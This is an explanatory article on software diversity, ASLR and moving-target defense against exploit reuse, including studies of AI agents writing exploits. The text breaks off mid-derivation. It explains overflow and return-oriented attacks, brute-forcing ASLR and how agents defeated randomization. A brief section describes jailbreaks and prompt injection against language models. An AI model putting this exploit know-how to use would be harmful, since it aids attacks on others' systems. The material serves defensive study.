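# Artificial software diversity and moving-target defense against exploit reuse

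## What an exploit is, and why identical copies share it

Artificial software diversity is a group of computer-security techniques that give different machines different versions of the same program. The versions do the same job but differ in internal details that an attacker has to get right, such as where a piece of data sits in memory. In moving-target defense, the defender keeps changing such details, or other parts of a system's configuration, while the system is in use. Both approaches address a weakness of mass-produced software. Vendors ship identical copies, so an attack developed on one copy will usually work on the rest.

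A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an outsider make a system do what its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. Artificial diversity mostly leaves the vulnerability in place and tries to make the exploit fail. A *monoculture* is a population of systems so alike that one exploit works on most of them. Once a defender has diversified the population, each version is a *variant*, and its *key* is the secret random choice that makes it differ from the others. *Reach* is the largest share of a population that one fixed attack compromises with a single try on each member. If a thousand machines run the same vulnerable program and nothing else protects them, the reach is 1. If the defender splits them evenly among ten variants, each needing its own exploit, the reach falls to a tenth.

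### How an overflow takes over a program

The classic case is the buffer overflow. When a program calls one of its functions, it sets aside a block of memory for that function, the stack frame. The frame holds the function's working data. It also holds the return address, which is the place in the code where the processor should carry on once the function has finished. Suppose a function reads a name from the network into a buffer of 64 bytes:

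| Place in the frame | Normal contents | After an input that is too long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bytes 0 to 63 | Buffer for the name | Bytes the attacker sent |
| Bytes 64 to 71 | Other saved data | Bytes the attacker sent |
| Bytes 72 to 79 | Return address | An address the attacker picked |

The C language does not require a program to check that an input fits its buffer. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, traced one famous break-in to a standard library routine that reads input with no limit on its length. The surplus bytes overwrite neighboring memory, including the return address. Nothing visible happens until the function finishes, when the processor fetches the false address and continues from there.

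Early attackers put their own machine instructions into the buffer and pointed the return address at them, a technique called code injection. The lecture slides *Memory Concerns Exploitation Techniques* date the first documented overflow attack to 1972, code injection to 1988 and the non-executable stack, an early countermeasure, to 1997. A buffer holds data, which the processor should never need to run, so the operating system, with help from the hardware, marks each region of memory as writable or executable but never both. A program that tries to run instructions from a writable region crashes. *WarGames in memory* (2013) treats code injection as a problem that this protection had ended by about 2006.

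Attackers then turned to code-reuse attacks, which run pieces of the victim's own code in an order the attacker chooses. That code is in memory already marked executable, so the protection does not apply. *Return-Oriented Programming* describes the best-known form. The attacker searches the program for *gadgets*, which are short runs of instructions that end in a return, and writes a series of false return addresses to the stack where an older attack needed one. Each gadget performs a small operation and then passes control to the next. With enough gadgets, the attacker can produce whatever behavior injected code would have produced.

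### What the attacker must know beforehand

These attacks depend on exact numbers. For code injection, the attacker has to know the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address (72 bytes in the picture above) and the address where the injected instructions will sit. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, called attack scripts of this type "brittle" for that reason. For code reuse, the attacker also needs to know the address of every gadget in the chain and the instruction bytes stored there, because a gadget that does something slightly different is normally useless. An error of a few bytes anywhere tends to crash the program, which is much less harmful to its owner than losing control of it.

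An attacker can get these numbers from any identical copy. They install the same release, measure the distances and list the gadgets, and then know the layout of every other installation without touching any of them. In *Software Profiling Options and Their Effects on Security Based Diversification*, Murphy, Larsen and colleagues describe the purpose of diversifying compiled programs as removing this ability to prepare an attack by studying one's own copy. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) make the economic argument that mass distribution of identical software makes mass exploitation easier.

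### Language models as identical copies

A language model is also software that many people run in identical form. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that determine how likely the model makes each possible continuation of a text. A developer normally trains one set and serves it to all its customers. The *prompt* is the text the model is given to continue, including the deploying company's instructions, the user's message, and any documents or web pages supplied with them. It can change from one request to the next while the weights stay fixed. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and in *sampling*, the surrounding software picks one, usually at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Here, a *copy* of a language model means a running instance with the same weights as the others, whatever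 its prompt or sampling settings.

Two kinds of attack matter for the comparison. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually someone else, who places text in material the model will read, and the model wrongly follows that text as an instruction. For example, a model asked to summarize a web page may act on a sentence hidden in the page as though its user had written it.

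Neither attack involves a memory address, but an attacker can still develop the wording against one copy and send it to the others, which saves effort just as it does against a monoculture of programs. It is much less obvious what would correspond to the 72 bytes, a detail that the attack depends on and that legitimate users never notice.

### From reliability to security

Engineers first tried software diversity as a protection against accidental faults. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) dates the early experiments to the mid-1970s, when researchers wanted embedded systems to keep working despite bugs. In one method, N-version programming, separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program in the hope that they would not all make the same mistake.

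The connection to attacks came with the Morris worm, which Spafford analyzed. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and this one spread on 2 November 1988 through an Internet of roughly 60,000 computers. It got in through an overflow in finger, a service for looking up users; a debugging feature left on in the mail program sendmail; guessed passwords; and lists of machines that trusted one another. Yet it could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running variants of BSD Unix. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, adds that the overflow worked only on VAXes with one release of BSD and failed when the worm tried it on a Sun. The sendmail route needed no memory address, but it still ended in loading a compiled program, and the worm carried one for the VAX and one for the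 Sun.

Most machines on the network were therefore never in danger. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that "Diversity is good" and compared it directly to genetic diversity. Nobody had planned this diversity, and nobody knows exactly how many machines it protected. The familiar figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from a guess that 10 percent of the machines on MIT's own network were infected, which others scaled up to the whole Internet.

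Cohen (1993), in *Operating system protection through program evolution*, proposed using software to create such differences deliberately. Lecture slides about the paper, which have the same title, quote him naming "the static nature of defense" as a major reason why attacks succeed. The software would turn a program into equivalent versions by swapping instructions for others with the same effect, reordering them, adding or removing jumps, inserting garbage code, or encoding parts of the program and decoding them as it runs. An attacker who defeats one version might then be unable to use the same attack on the next, and each version would be harder to analyze.

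The defender wants versions of a program that agree on every legitimate input and behave differently on the others. Cohen's criterion for equivalence, which the slides give as identical outputs for identical inputs, is too strict for this if taken literally. An exploit is also an input, and versions that all responded to it in the same way would all be compromised.

### Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley

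Forrest and colleagues, then at the University of New Mexico, based their 1997 proposal on that distinction. All copies of a program must share the behavior that the programming language guarantees. Many other details, such as the order of variables in memory, are arbitrary but are the same in every copy out of habit. Forrest's group wanted to randomize everything the language leaves open.

Their case for doing so came from biology. An ecosystem that comes to depend on a few species is more easily disrupted by fire, infestation and disease. Low genetic diversity harms endangered species and closely bred animals. Vertebrates' immune systems differ between individuals, which slows the spread of disease through a population. The authors granted that manufacturers of computers and software have good reasons to aim for uniformity instead. Identical systems behave consistently, programs move easily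 between them, and debugging, distribution and maintenance all cost less. But identical systems also share every error, and the danger grows with the number of connected machines.

The paper lays down four guidelines:

1. Preserve high-level functionality, so that users see the same behavior everywhere.
2. Put the diversity where it will most disrupt known or anticipated attacks.
3. Keep costs low, both in running time and in upkeep. Changes at load time should be cheaper than changes at compile time, and both far cheaper than having programmers write several versions.
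4. Get the diversity from randomization, which the authors expected to scale better than variations designed with knowledge of each property.

The paper also answers the complaint that randomization is security through obscurity. It argues that all security rests on some secret, usually a password or private key, and that randomization automatically supplies new secrets that an attacker needs but correct code never does.

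For a demonstration, they modified the C compiler gcc. Whenever a function allocated more than 16 bytes of stack space at once, the modified compiler added a random extra amount of between 8 and 64 bytes, in steps of 8. They then compiled lpr, the Unix program that sends files to a printer, and ran an attack on it that had been posted to a security mailing list in October 1996. The attack gave lpr an overlong argument to overflow a fixed-size buffer. With the padding in place, the overflow no longer replaced the return address, so the attack failed. Timing tests on two other programs, the compressor gzip and gcc itself, showed negligible differences. The padding appeared to increase stack use by 10 to 15 percent.

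The padding gives real but small protection. Eight possible paddings provide three bits of *entropy*, a measure of the key's unpredictability in which *n* bits mean 2^*n* equally likely values. In a frame with one padded buffer, an attacker who knows the scheme can write an exploit for one of the eight distances and expect it to work on about one machine in eight, or about 125 of a thousand machines running separately compiled copies. An attacker who can keep trying against one machine, where the padding stays the same, needs at most eight attempts.

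The test also did not involve an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows how the defense works, though not the key, and designs the attack against it. The lpr attack predated the defense and was written for the unpadded layout. Every padded build changed that layout by at least 8 bytes, so a fixed shift, the same in every copy, might well have stopped the attack too. The experiment therefore shows that the attack depended on the distance to the return address, but it provides little evidence of how much protection the randomness adds. Forrest and colleagues also noted that the padding hid this distance but did not affect the instructions that the attacker wanted to run, which sat at a predictable location elsewhere in memory. They named that location as a candidate for randomization in future work.

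They also made clear that many security holes are in programs that behave exactly as written. Randomizing details the code doesn't specify cannot help with those holes.

### The monoculture dispute of 2003

Up to this point the argument had stayed mostly among researchers. In August 2003 the Blaster worm used a buffer overflow in Windows to infect more than 1.4 million systems in under a month. On 24 September the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, published a report by seven security specialists. The report, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), put the Windows share of consumer client software sold in the United States at 94 percent. It argued that redundancy, meaning spare machines of the same kind, protects against random faults but not against a failure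 that cascades from machine to machine, because the spares have the same vulnerabilities. To guard against cascading failures, a society needs different kinds of machine, as a farmer needs more than one crop. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job at the security firm @Stake, a Microsoft business partner. Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved.

In 2003, *IEEE Security & Privacy* published an essay by Geer and a reply by Dave Aucsmith under the heading *Monoculture*. Geer repeated that an attack spreads most easily when all platforms are alike. Aucsmith replied that diversity has a cost, and his case is better than advocates of diversity tended to acknowledge. A firm that runs several platforms must buy, operate and maintain all of them, and must write its in-house applications for each. An airline does not keep different types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of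 them. Aucsmith also used the biological analogy to support his own position, arguing that organisms vary in their defenses but share basic chemistry such as the Krebs cycle, much as computers vary in their firewalls and antivirus software but share their interfaces.

Bruce Schneier signed the 2003 report, but by 2010 he had moved much of the way toward its critics. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he judged one operating system locked down by experts to be far more secure than two maintained by less expert staff. He also noted that machines with the same operating system still differ in patches, firewalls and configuration, which he gave as one reason the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

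Geer had encountered a version of that last point in 2004, when he debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. In his speech, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), he replied that a monoculture does not require identical machines, only enough common vulnerability to pass a critical threshold. This seems right, and it also applies to systems that only appear diverse. Geer's example was a set of attacks the year before on network-management software (SNMP). The affected products were nominally separate, but virtually all of them used the same code base to read a complicated data format. This is a *shared failure*, in which one input defeats several supposedly different systems for the same reason.

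### How far the biological analogy holds

A blight does not pick its field. Stamp, in *Risks of Monoculture*, observed that biological attackers find their targets at random, whereas people who attack computers choose them, and a monoculture promises the more spectacular result. On this view uniformity does double damage, by spreading an attack and by inviting it. The invitation cannot be the whole story. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* objected that the Apache web server ran more sites than Microsoft's, and that sendmail was more widespread still, yet the recent worms had gone for Microsoft. Poor code and personal dislike also guide attackers. (The article's claim that sendmail had escaped such worms overlooks 1988.)

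Unlike a plant disease, an attacker can also choose to develop a new exploit for the systems that survive the first one. Cowan (2003), writing on the Bugtraq security mailing list during the Blaster outbreak, warned against applying lessons from fault tolerance for this reason. An intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, and the defender pays about twice as much to run them. Geer answered the general objection by arguing that an intelligent opponent only speeds up evolution. He may be right, but the speed still matters to a defender with only two variants, because an attacker who needs a week for each can defeat both in two weeks.

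The monoculture analogy, as people used it in 2003, is weakest on the number of varieties needed. South American farmers grew hundreds of potato varieties, and in Schneier's words "two is little better than one." Charney, on the other side of the debate, made the same complaint. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports his example of the Slammer worm, which infected a tiny fraction of 1 percent of the machines on the Internet and still measurably slowed the network. If so few machines can do that, he said, operating systems would have to be diversified "not into two but into millions", and he did not see how that could work in practice.

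Stamp was surely correct about operating systems written by people. Randomization is the obvious way to produce millions of variants, and his column already contained the idea. He suggested that software makers could produce instances of a program that all function alike and contain the same overflow, but whose code differs so much that an attacker would probably need to craft a separate attack for each. Windows and Linux have mostly different flaws, so an attacker who can exploit one usually needs a new vulnerability to exploit the other. Automatic variants share the flaw, so the attacker needs only a new randomization key, and the protection depends on how hard that key is to guess or steal.

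Looking back on his work with Forrest and Ackley, Somayaji (2007) wrote in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis* that the problem had been framed biologically but that the solutions "are not biological at all." Living things get their variety from sex, death and the splitting of species, none of which carries over to ordinary code. He also wrote that uniformity in software is generally an advantage because it saves users and administrators effort. Artificial diversity aims to keep that advantage by letting everybody buy, learn and patch the same product while the underlying details differ. Naraine (2006) reports in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that Microsoft announced code-scrambling diversity for Windows Vista in March 2006. The mechanism that shipped was address-space layout randomization, which loads a program's code and data at randomly chosen memory addresses.

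## Deciding whether variation can stop an attack

Before choosing how to vary a program, a defender has to determine whether the attack depends on a detail that can differ between copies without changing what the program does, such as the distance from a buffer to the return address. Variation can't stop an attack that only needs the login page to accept the correct password, because every working copy has to do that.

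| Kind of attack | What it depends on | Can variation stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory corruption | Addresses, distances between items in memory, instruction bytes | Yes, if the defender varies the detail this attack uses |
| Database injection | A program that pastes users' text into its database commands | Mostly no |
| Logic error | A rule that the programmers got wrong | No |
| Stolen password | A login that accepts the right password | No |
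| Bad configuration | A setting that the owner chose or never changed | Mostly no |

In a database injection, the attacker types text into a field such as a search box, the program pastes it into a command for its database, and the database treats part of the text as a command. Moving the program's code and data around in memory does not prevent this, because the same text still reaches the database. To interfere with the attack, the defender would have to vary the command language itself. The program and the database could use secret spellings for the command words, so that the database would not recognize the attacker's ordinary spellings. Pucella and Schneider, in *Independence From Obfuscation*, mention similar schemes for a processor's instruction codes and for the names of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system.

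In a typical logic error, an online shop shows any customer's invoice to anyone who changes the invoice number in the page's address, because the programmers forgot to check who was asking. Every correct variant of the program omits the same check. An attacker with a stolen password may not need an error at all. Passwords already differ from user to user, but that doesn't help once the attacker has the right one. Variation is slightly more useful against configuration mistakes. If a manufacturer gives each device its own default password, the devices no longer share one that an attacker could reuse. But a database that its owner leaves open to the whole Internet stays open however the software arranges its memory.

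Real attacks often combine several methods of entry. A randomized memory layout would have interfered with the Morris worm's buffer overflow but not with its other three methods.

Even for memory corruption, the defender has to vary something the attack depends on. The stack padding that Forrest's group tested varied distances within the stack but not the stack's location. Moving a whole region of memory to a random address leaves the distances inside it unchanged, so an overflow that only has to reach a neighboring variable may still work.

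An attacker who finds one way blocked can also try another. Birman and Schneider (2009) base their analysis on such reactions in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. They argue that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defense, and that the conventional view of monocultures as exceptionally vulnerable is too simple. The table suggests why this combination could work. One product is easier to configure well than several, and automatic variation deals with memory corruption. Neither measure does much about an attacker who abuses trust, for instance by logging in as somebody else. Their workshop report, *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, discusses what defending against such "trust attacks" requires.

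### What randomization can guarantee

Pucella and Schneider formalize this question using a program, a public method for varying it and a secret key, which together produce a variant. For a given set of keys, an attack is *resistable* if it makes one variant behave in a way that some other variant cannot. An *interface attack* has the same effect in every variant because it exploits behavior that the designers intended, even if unwisely. Pucella and Schneider call automatic diversity useless against interface attacks, and add that nothing distinguishes these attacks from ordinary input unless somebody has separately specified what the program should do, such as which invoice the shop's software should show.

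One example is a short program that stores the number 42 in an array at a position the user supplies. Positions 0, 1 and 2 are harmless, but a certain position outside the array makes the program overwrite a neighboring variable. In a variant with extra padding, a different position has this effect instead. The flaw is still there, but the attacker doesn't know which input triggers it as long as the padding stays secret.

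They then compare randomization with *strong typing*, the checking that languages such as Java use to stop a program from writing past the end of an array. For a small C-like language, they prove that strong typing halts the program on every resistable attack against the address-randomizing method they study. Strong typing also halts some runs in which all the variants would have behaved alike. They describe randomization as *probabilistic* type checking, in which an illegal memory operation stops the program with some probability *p* and otherwise goes ahead.

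Randomization offers a weaker guarantee, and the authors say that eliminating vulnerabilities is better than making them hard to exploit. The case for it is practical. Strong typing is not always an option for old code, and checking every array access can slow a program down, but a defender can randomize compiled code written in any language. Randomization also usually stops an attack by crashing the program, which is a poor result when the attacker wants to stop the service.

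Even an attack that succeeds on 999 out of 1,000 variants counts as "resistable", because one variant behaves differently. A defender therefore needs to know how much of the population an attack compromises as well as whether variation can affect it. Pucella and Schneider also prove that, when a method allows infinitely many keys, no checker of the general kind they consider can flag exactly those inputs that are resistable under some finite set of keys.

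### Calculating reach

The definition of reach translates into a formula:

*R* = max over *x* of (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*)

*N* is the number of members in the population, *x* is an attack, and *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the chance that an adaptive attacker using *x* succeeds on member *i* in one try. The average of these chances over all *N* members is the share of the population that the attacker can expect to compromise. The formula takes the maximum over attacks because a defender should assume that the attacker will choose the best one available.

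If the programs are identical and run under the same conditions, *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the same for every program, and *R* is the success rate of the best exploit. An exploit that works every time gives *R* = 1.

Now suppose that each member has its own key, drawn at random from 2^*n* equally likely values, and that the attack works only if it contains the right key. Any fixed attack contains one guess, which matches any given member's key with probability 2^−*n*, whatever the guess. The average over members is therefore also 2^−*n*, and choosing a different attack does not improve it, so *R* = 2^−*n*. With 16 secret bits, one attack sent once to each of a million machines should compromise about 15 of them.

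An exploit's reach, the share of machines it works on, depends on how many bits the attack has to guess, not how many the system randomizes. If a system randomizes 28 bits of an address but an attack can succeed by getting four of them right, the reach is 1 in 16. An interface attack doesn't have to guess any bits, so its reach is 1 however long the key is. Reach also depends on how evenly the variants are spread across machines. If one of a thousand variants runs on 40 percent of the machines, an exploit for that variant has a reach of at least 0.4.

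An attack with low reach can still compromise some machines. If a company has 65,536 machines with 16-bit keys, one attempt on each will compromise one machine on average, and the chance of compromising at least one is about 63 percent. That may be enough for an intruder who only needs a foothold. In *Software Monoculture*, Schneider makes a related objection to mixed networks, which he considers roughly as secure as their weakest component. His objection applies to separately written products, each with its own flaws. Automatic variants all contain the same flaw, so adding more of them does not add new ways in. The formula also assumes only one attempt per member, and an attacker who can keep guessing does much better.

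### The attacker's bill

Reach describes one fixed attack, but an attacker can pay to develop another. Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to develop and works on a million identical hosts, so the attacker pays 10 cents a host. If the defender divides the hosts equally among 1,000 variants, and each variant takes the same work to exploit, attacking them all costs $100 million, or $100 a host.

The second exploit will usually take less effort than the first, because the attacker already understands the flaw. If *D* is the effort needed to develop the first exploit, *A* the effort needed to adapt it to each additional variant, *V* the number of variants and *N* the number of hosts, the effort per host is (*D* + (*V* − 1)*A*)/*N*.

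| A million hosts | Total cost | Cost per host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 variants, $100,000 for each | $100 million | $100 |
| 1,000 variants, $1,000 for each after the first | about $1.1 million | about $1 |
| A variant for every host, $1,000 for each after the first | about $1 billion | about $1,000 |

A criminal who earns $5 from each infected machine would attack the identical population and the one with 1,000 variants and cheap adaptation, but would lose money attacking the other two. When adaptation gets cheaper, the defender can compensate by making more variants, but only until every host has its own. After that, the attacker's cost per host is roughly *A*, and the defender has to raise *A*.

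The calculation applies to attackers who want to compromise many machines. A spy who wants one particular machine needs one exploit with or without variation, and variation helps only if the spy cannot find out which variant the target runs. The table also applies only if the attacker can get a copy of each variant to work on. If the attacker has no copy and the key is hard to guess, adapting the exploit may be impossible. If the exploit can read the key from the victim while it runs, adapting it takes almost no effort.

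### Exploits written by AI

Developing an exploit used to require paying skilled people for days or weeks of work. In 2026 several groups measured the cost of using an AI agent instead, where an agent is a language model that can run commands, look at the results and try again.

In an early experiment described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The agents wrote more than 40 exploits across six scenarios with various defenses and restrictions. A run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario combined address randomization with several other protections, including hardware that keeps a protected copy of return addresses. GPT-5.2 succeeded in just over three hours for about $50, or closer to $150 including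 parallel runs. Heelan notes that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agents also relied on known gaps in the protections and did not find new general ways to defeat them.

A much larger test is more encouraging for defenders. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google staff, tested agents on 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw, and had two hours to produce an exploit. With the standard defenses off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers reran those successful tasks with the defenses on, the two models succeeded on 45 and 21.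 Five other models had 92 successes in total with the defenses off, but only three with them on, all by GPT-5.4.

The defenses stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80 percent of GPT-5.5's. These results cannot be attributed to randomization alone, because the defenses also included stack canaries (secret values that reveal an overflow before the function returns) and a sandbox around V8's working memory. Some of the exploits that still worked defeated randomization directly. In several cases the agent overwrote only part of an address, which left few random bits to guess. In others it used side effects that revealed the kernel's location, or targets it could use without knowing that location.

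V8's sandbox was a harder obstacle at that time. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) found that publicly available models could not reliably produce what an attacker needs to escape the sandbox, even when given the fix for the flaw. Mythos Preview could, and Lee and Brumley expected public models to catch up.

An attacker often has only the compiled program. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in this situation on 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects, giving them a vulnerable program and its repaired version, both without source code. GPT-5.6 found an input that triggered the flaw in 88 tasks and wrote a working exploit in 20. When the researchers rebuilt the programs for those 20 tasks with standard hardening, including support for loading the code at a random address, only two exploits succeeded. They caution that chance differences between runs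 and some technical failures also contributed to the drop.

The two attacks that survived suggest that randomization works only if the program doesn't leak addresses and the attacker can't keep guessing. In one, the agent worked out the memory layout from addresses that the program printed in its diagnostic messages. In the other, it connected to the service repeatedly until its remaining guess was right. Neither attack broke the randomization method itself.

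Shehada and Qian (2026) come closest to measuring *A*, the cost of adaptation, in *Aftershock*. They took flaws that Linux developers had already repaired and tested whether an ordinary Android app could use them to take over a device that lacked the repair. Their agent, based on GPT-5.6, triggered 38 flaws and produced working exploits for 17, with kernel address randomization and the other production defenses on. The median cost was $321. Including the failures and the search for suitable flaws, each exploit cost $1,692.

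Each exploit ran ten times, each time on a freshly started virtual device, and the median success rate was 90 percent. The kernel picks a new random address every time it starts, so a typical exploit in this group would have a reach of about 0.9 among devices with the same vulnerable kernel. If the attacker had to guess *n* bits, the reach would be 2^−*n*. These figures cover only the exploits that worked. For the other 21 flaws, the agent produced nothing that passed the final test.

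Next, the agent adapted each of the 17 exploits to two other Android kernel builds, a newer one from the same branch and one from a neighboring branch. All 34 attempts succeeded. Within the same branch, the agent mostly updated constants such as addresses and offsets, at a median cost of $11.59. For the neighboring branch, it often had to rebuild chains of gadgets, and the median cost was $32.51. Artificial diversity varies these same constants and gadgets. Some adaptations cost far more than the median, so an attacker who wants every variant would pay an average of about $65 per adaptation within the branch and $183 for the neighboring one.

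| Test | Standard defenses | Working exploits | Cost of each, including failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heelan, hardest scenario | On | 1 | about $150 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Off | 120 of 898 | about $259 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Off | 20 of 100 | about $141 |
| Shehada and Qian | On | 17 of 38 | $1,692 |

The costs for the two tests with defenses off are total spending divided by the number of successes. The four figures cover targets of very different difficulty, and three of them involve flaws that somebody else had already found. They also assume that refusals or safety filters don't stop the model from doing the work. When Wang's group turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 under the default instructions. Shehada and Qian, however, used only publicly available models.

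The formula gives a rough estimate using Shehada and Qian's figures of $1,692 for the first exploit and $183 for each adaptation. Attacking a million identical hosts would cost less than a fifth of a cent per host. With 1,000 variants, the cost would rise about a hundredfold, but only to about 18 cents per host, which would deter few criminals. A separate variant for every host would raise it to about $183, which would deter many of them. This estimate assumes that adapting an exploit to a randomized variant is no harder than adapting it to a neighboring kernel branch, and the agent had the source code of every kernel it targeted. None of these studies measured the cost of adapting an exploit to a variant that the attacker has never seen.

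Government tests point in the same direction. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking range, or practice network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had planted no flaw in it. This shows that a model can carry out an intrusion, but it does not isolate how much effort it takes to get past randomization.

Attackers are already benefiting from lower costs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new,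 and the agency's examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected interface. Both belong in the configuration row of the table, where artificial diversity helps little. An organization worried about these attacks should fix its configuration before considering randomization.

### Whether defenders gain as much

AI also makes it easier for defenders to find and repair flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI was enabling developers to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. An agent that can write exploits also helps a maintainer decide which repairs are urgent.

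However, a repair only protects a machine once it reaches it, and delivery has not sped up in the same way. Shehada and Qian traced their 17 flaws through the software for two models of Google's Pixel phone. In the eight cases where a fix arrived during the study, it came a median of 181 days after the original Linux repair. Almost two thirds of the factory software images they checked contained at least one of these flaws that was already public on the day of release.

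A patch helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. In a comparison of 20 tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues found that giving the agent the repaired program raised its success rate from 10 to 25 percent. If developers release patches faster but users don't install them faster, the time between release and installation could therefore become more dangerous.

AI can save defenders little labor in making variants, because compilers and operating systems already make them automatically. The defender's remaining costs are mostly in distributing, testing and supporting the variants. Once every host has its own variant, producing them more cheaply doesn't change the attacker's costs. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

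Heelan's account of why exploit writing suits AI gives defenders a better argument for randomization. An agent can set up a copy of the target, fail as often as it likes and check each attempt automatically, then use the finished exploit elsewhere. He is less sure about tasks where the agent must search on the real system and a wrong move can end the attempt for good. If attackers can download the same variant their victims run, they can develop and test the whole exploit in private. A secret key that differs on every machine forces them to do part of that work on the victim's system, where a wrong guess is likely to crash the program and may alert the owner.

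## Randomizing memory addresses

Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) gives every machine a secret key of this kind while letting vendors ship the same file to all customers. The operating system picks the key at random when the program starts, so an attacker can't find it by studying the file.

### What moves, and what moves together

A running program has its own private range of memory addresses, which the hardware translates into places in physical memory. No other program uses that range, so the operating system can put the program's code and data almost anywhere in it. ASLR works in four steps:

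1. The compiler produces *position-independent code*, which finds other code and data by their distance from the current instruction or through a table of addresses.
2. When the program starts, the operating system draws a random offset for each of several memory regions.
3. It places each region at its normal starting address plus the offset, and the loader fills in the tables to match.
4. The program keeps this layout until it exits.

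ASLR in this form comes from PaX, a set of security patches for the Linux kernel. On 32-bit x86 processors, PaX moved three regions separately:

| Region | Contents | Random bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executable | The program's own code and data, and the heap behind them | 16 |
| Mapped | Shared libraries, thread stacks, other blocks requested while running | 16 |
| Stack | The main stack | 24 |

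An address on these processors has 32 bits, but Linux allocates memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, so the lowest 12 bits of a page's starting address are always zero. PaX also did not randomize the top four bits, because scattering the regions more widely could leave no gap big enough for a large block of memory. That leaves 16 bits to randomize for code. The stack can shift in steps of 16 bytes, so it has 24 random bits.

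Within a library, nothing moves relative to anything else. Its functions call one another across distances that the linker fixed when it built the library. The operating system also saves memory by letting all running programs share one physical copy of the library's code. Shuffling the functions separately for each program would upset both arrangements. A library with thousands of functions therefore has a single key, and an attacker who learns the address of one function can calculate all the others from distances measured on their own copy. (Finer-grained methods vary those distances too.)

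Some programs cannot be moved to a random address because they lack a list of the places that would need changing. According to PaX's documentation, linkers usually left this list out of executables meant to load at a fixed address.

The 2014 survey *SoK*, by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, cites measurements by Payer showing that ASLR adds an overhead of 9 percent on 32-bit systems and 2 percent on 64-bit ones, on a standard set of processor benchmarks. The overhead is higher on 32-bit x86 because position-independent code ties up one of the processor's few registers. The survey also cites an estimate that a new defense must have an overhead below 5 to 10 percent to be widely adopted, so the 32-bit figure was near the limit.

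### Guessing 16 bits

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how long PaX could withstand an attacker who kept guessing addresses. They attacked the Apache web server on 32-bit Linux with ASLR and non-executable data switched on. That version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle module for Apache.

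The attack reused code from libc, the standard C library that almost every Unix program loads, so the attacker had to guess the mapped region's offset, which has 16 random bits. Such attacks usually also need a stack address, but Shacham's group avoided this by using a pointer that Apache had already left on the stack.

The way Apache handles connections also helped the attacker. A parent process starts child processes to serve visitors, and every child inherits the parent's memory layout. A wrong guess crashed one child, which the parent replaced with another that had the same layout. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which the attacker could observe from outside.

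In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds to gain control of the server, with an average of 216. At an average of 32,768 guesses per attack, that is about 150 guesses a second, so trying all 65,536 values would take a little over seven minutes. The slowest trial took nearly twice that long, so the speed probably varied a good deal between trials. Each guess used about 200 bytes of network traffic, or 6.4 megabytes for an average attack.

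### Why re-randomizing adds at most one bit

Shacham and colleagues showed that giving each new child process a fresh memory layout helps surprisingly little against attackers who guess addresses.

Suppose an attack has to guess *n* bits, so that 2^*n* layouts are possible. If the layout stays the same, the attacker can cross off each wrong value and never try it again. The right value is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list, so the chance of succeeding on exactly the *t*th try is 1/2^*n*. The expected number of tries is

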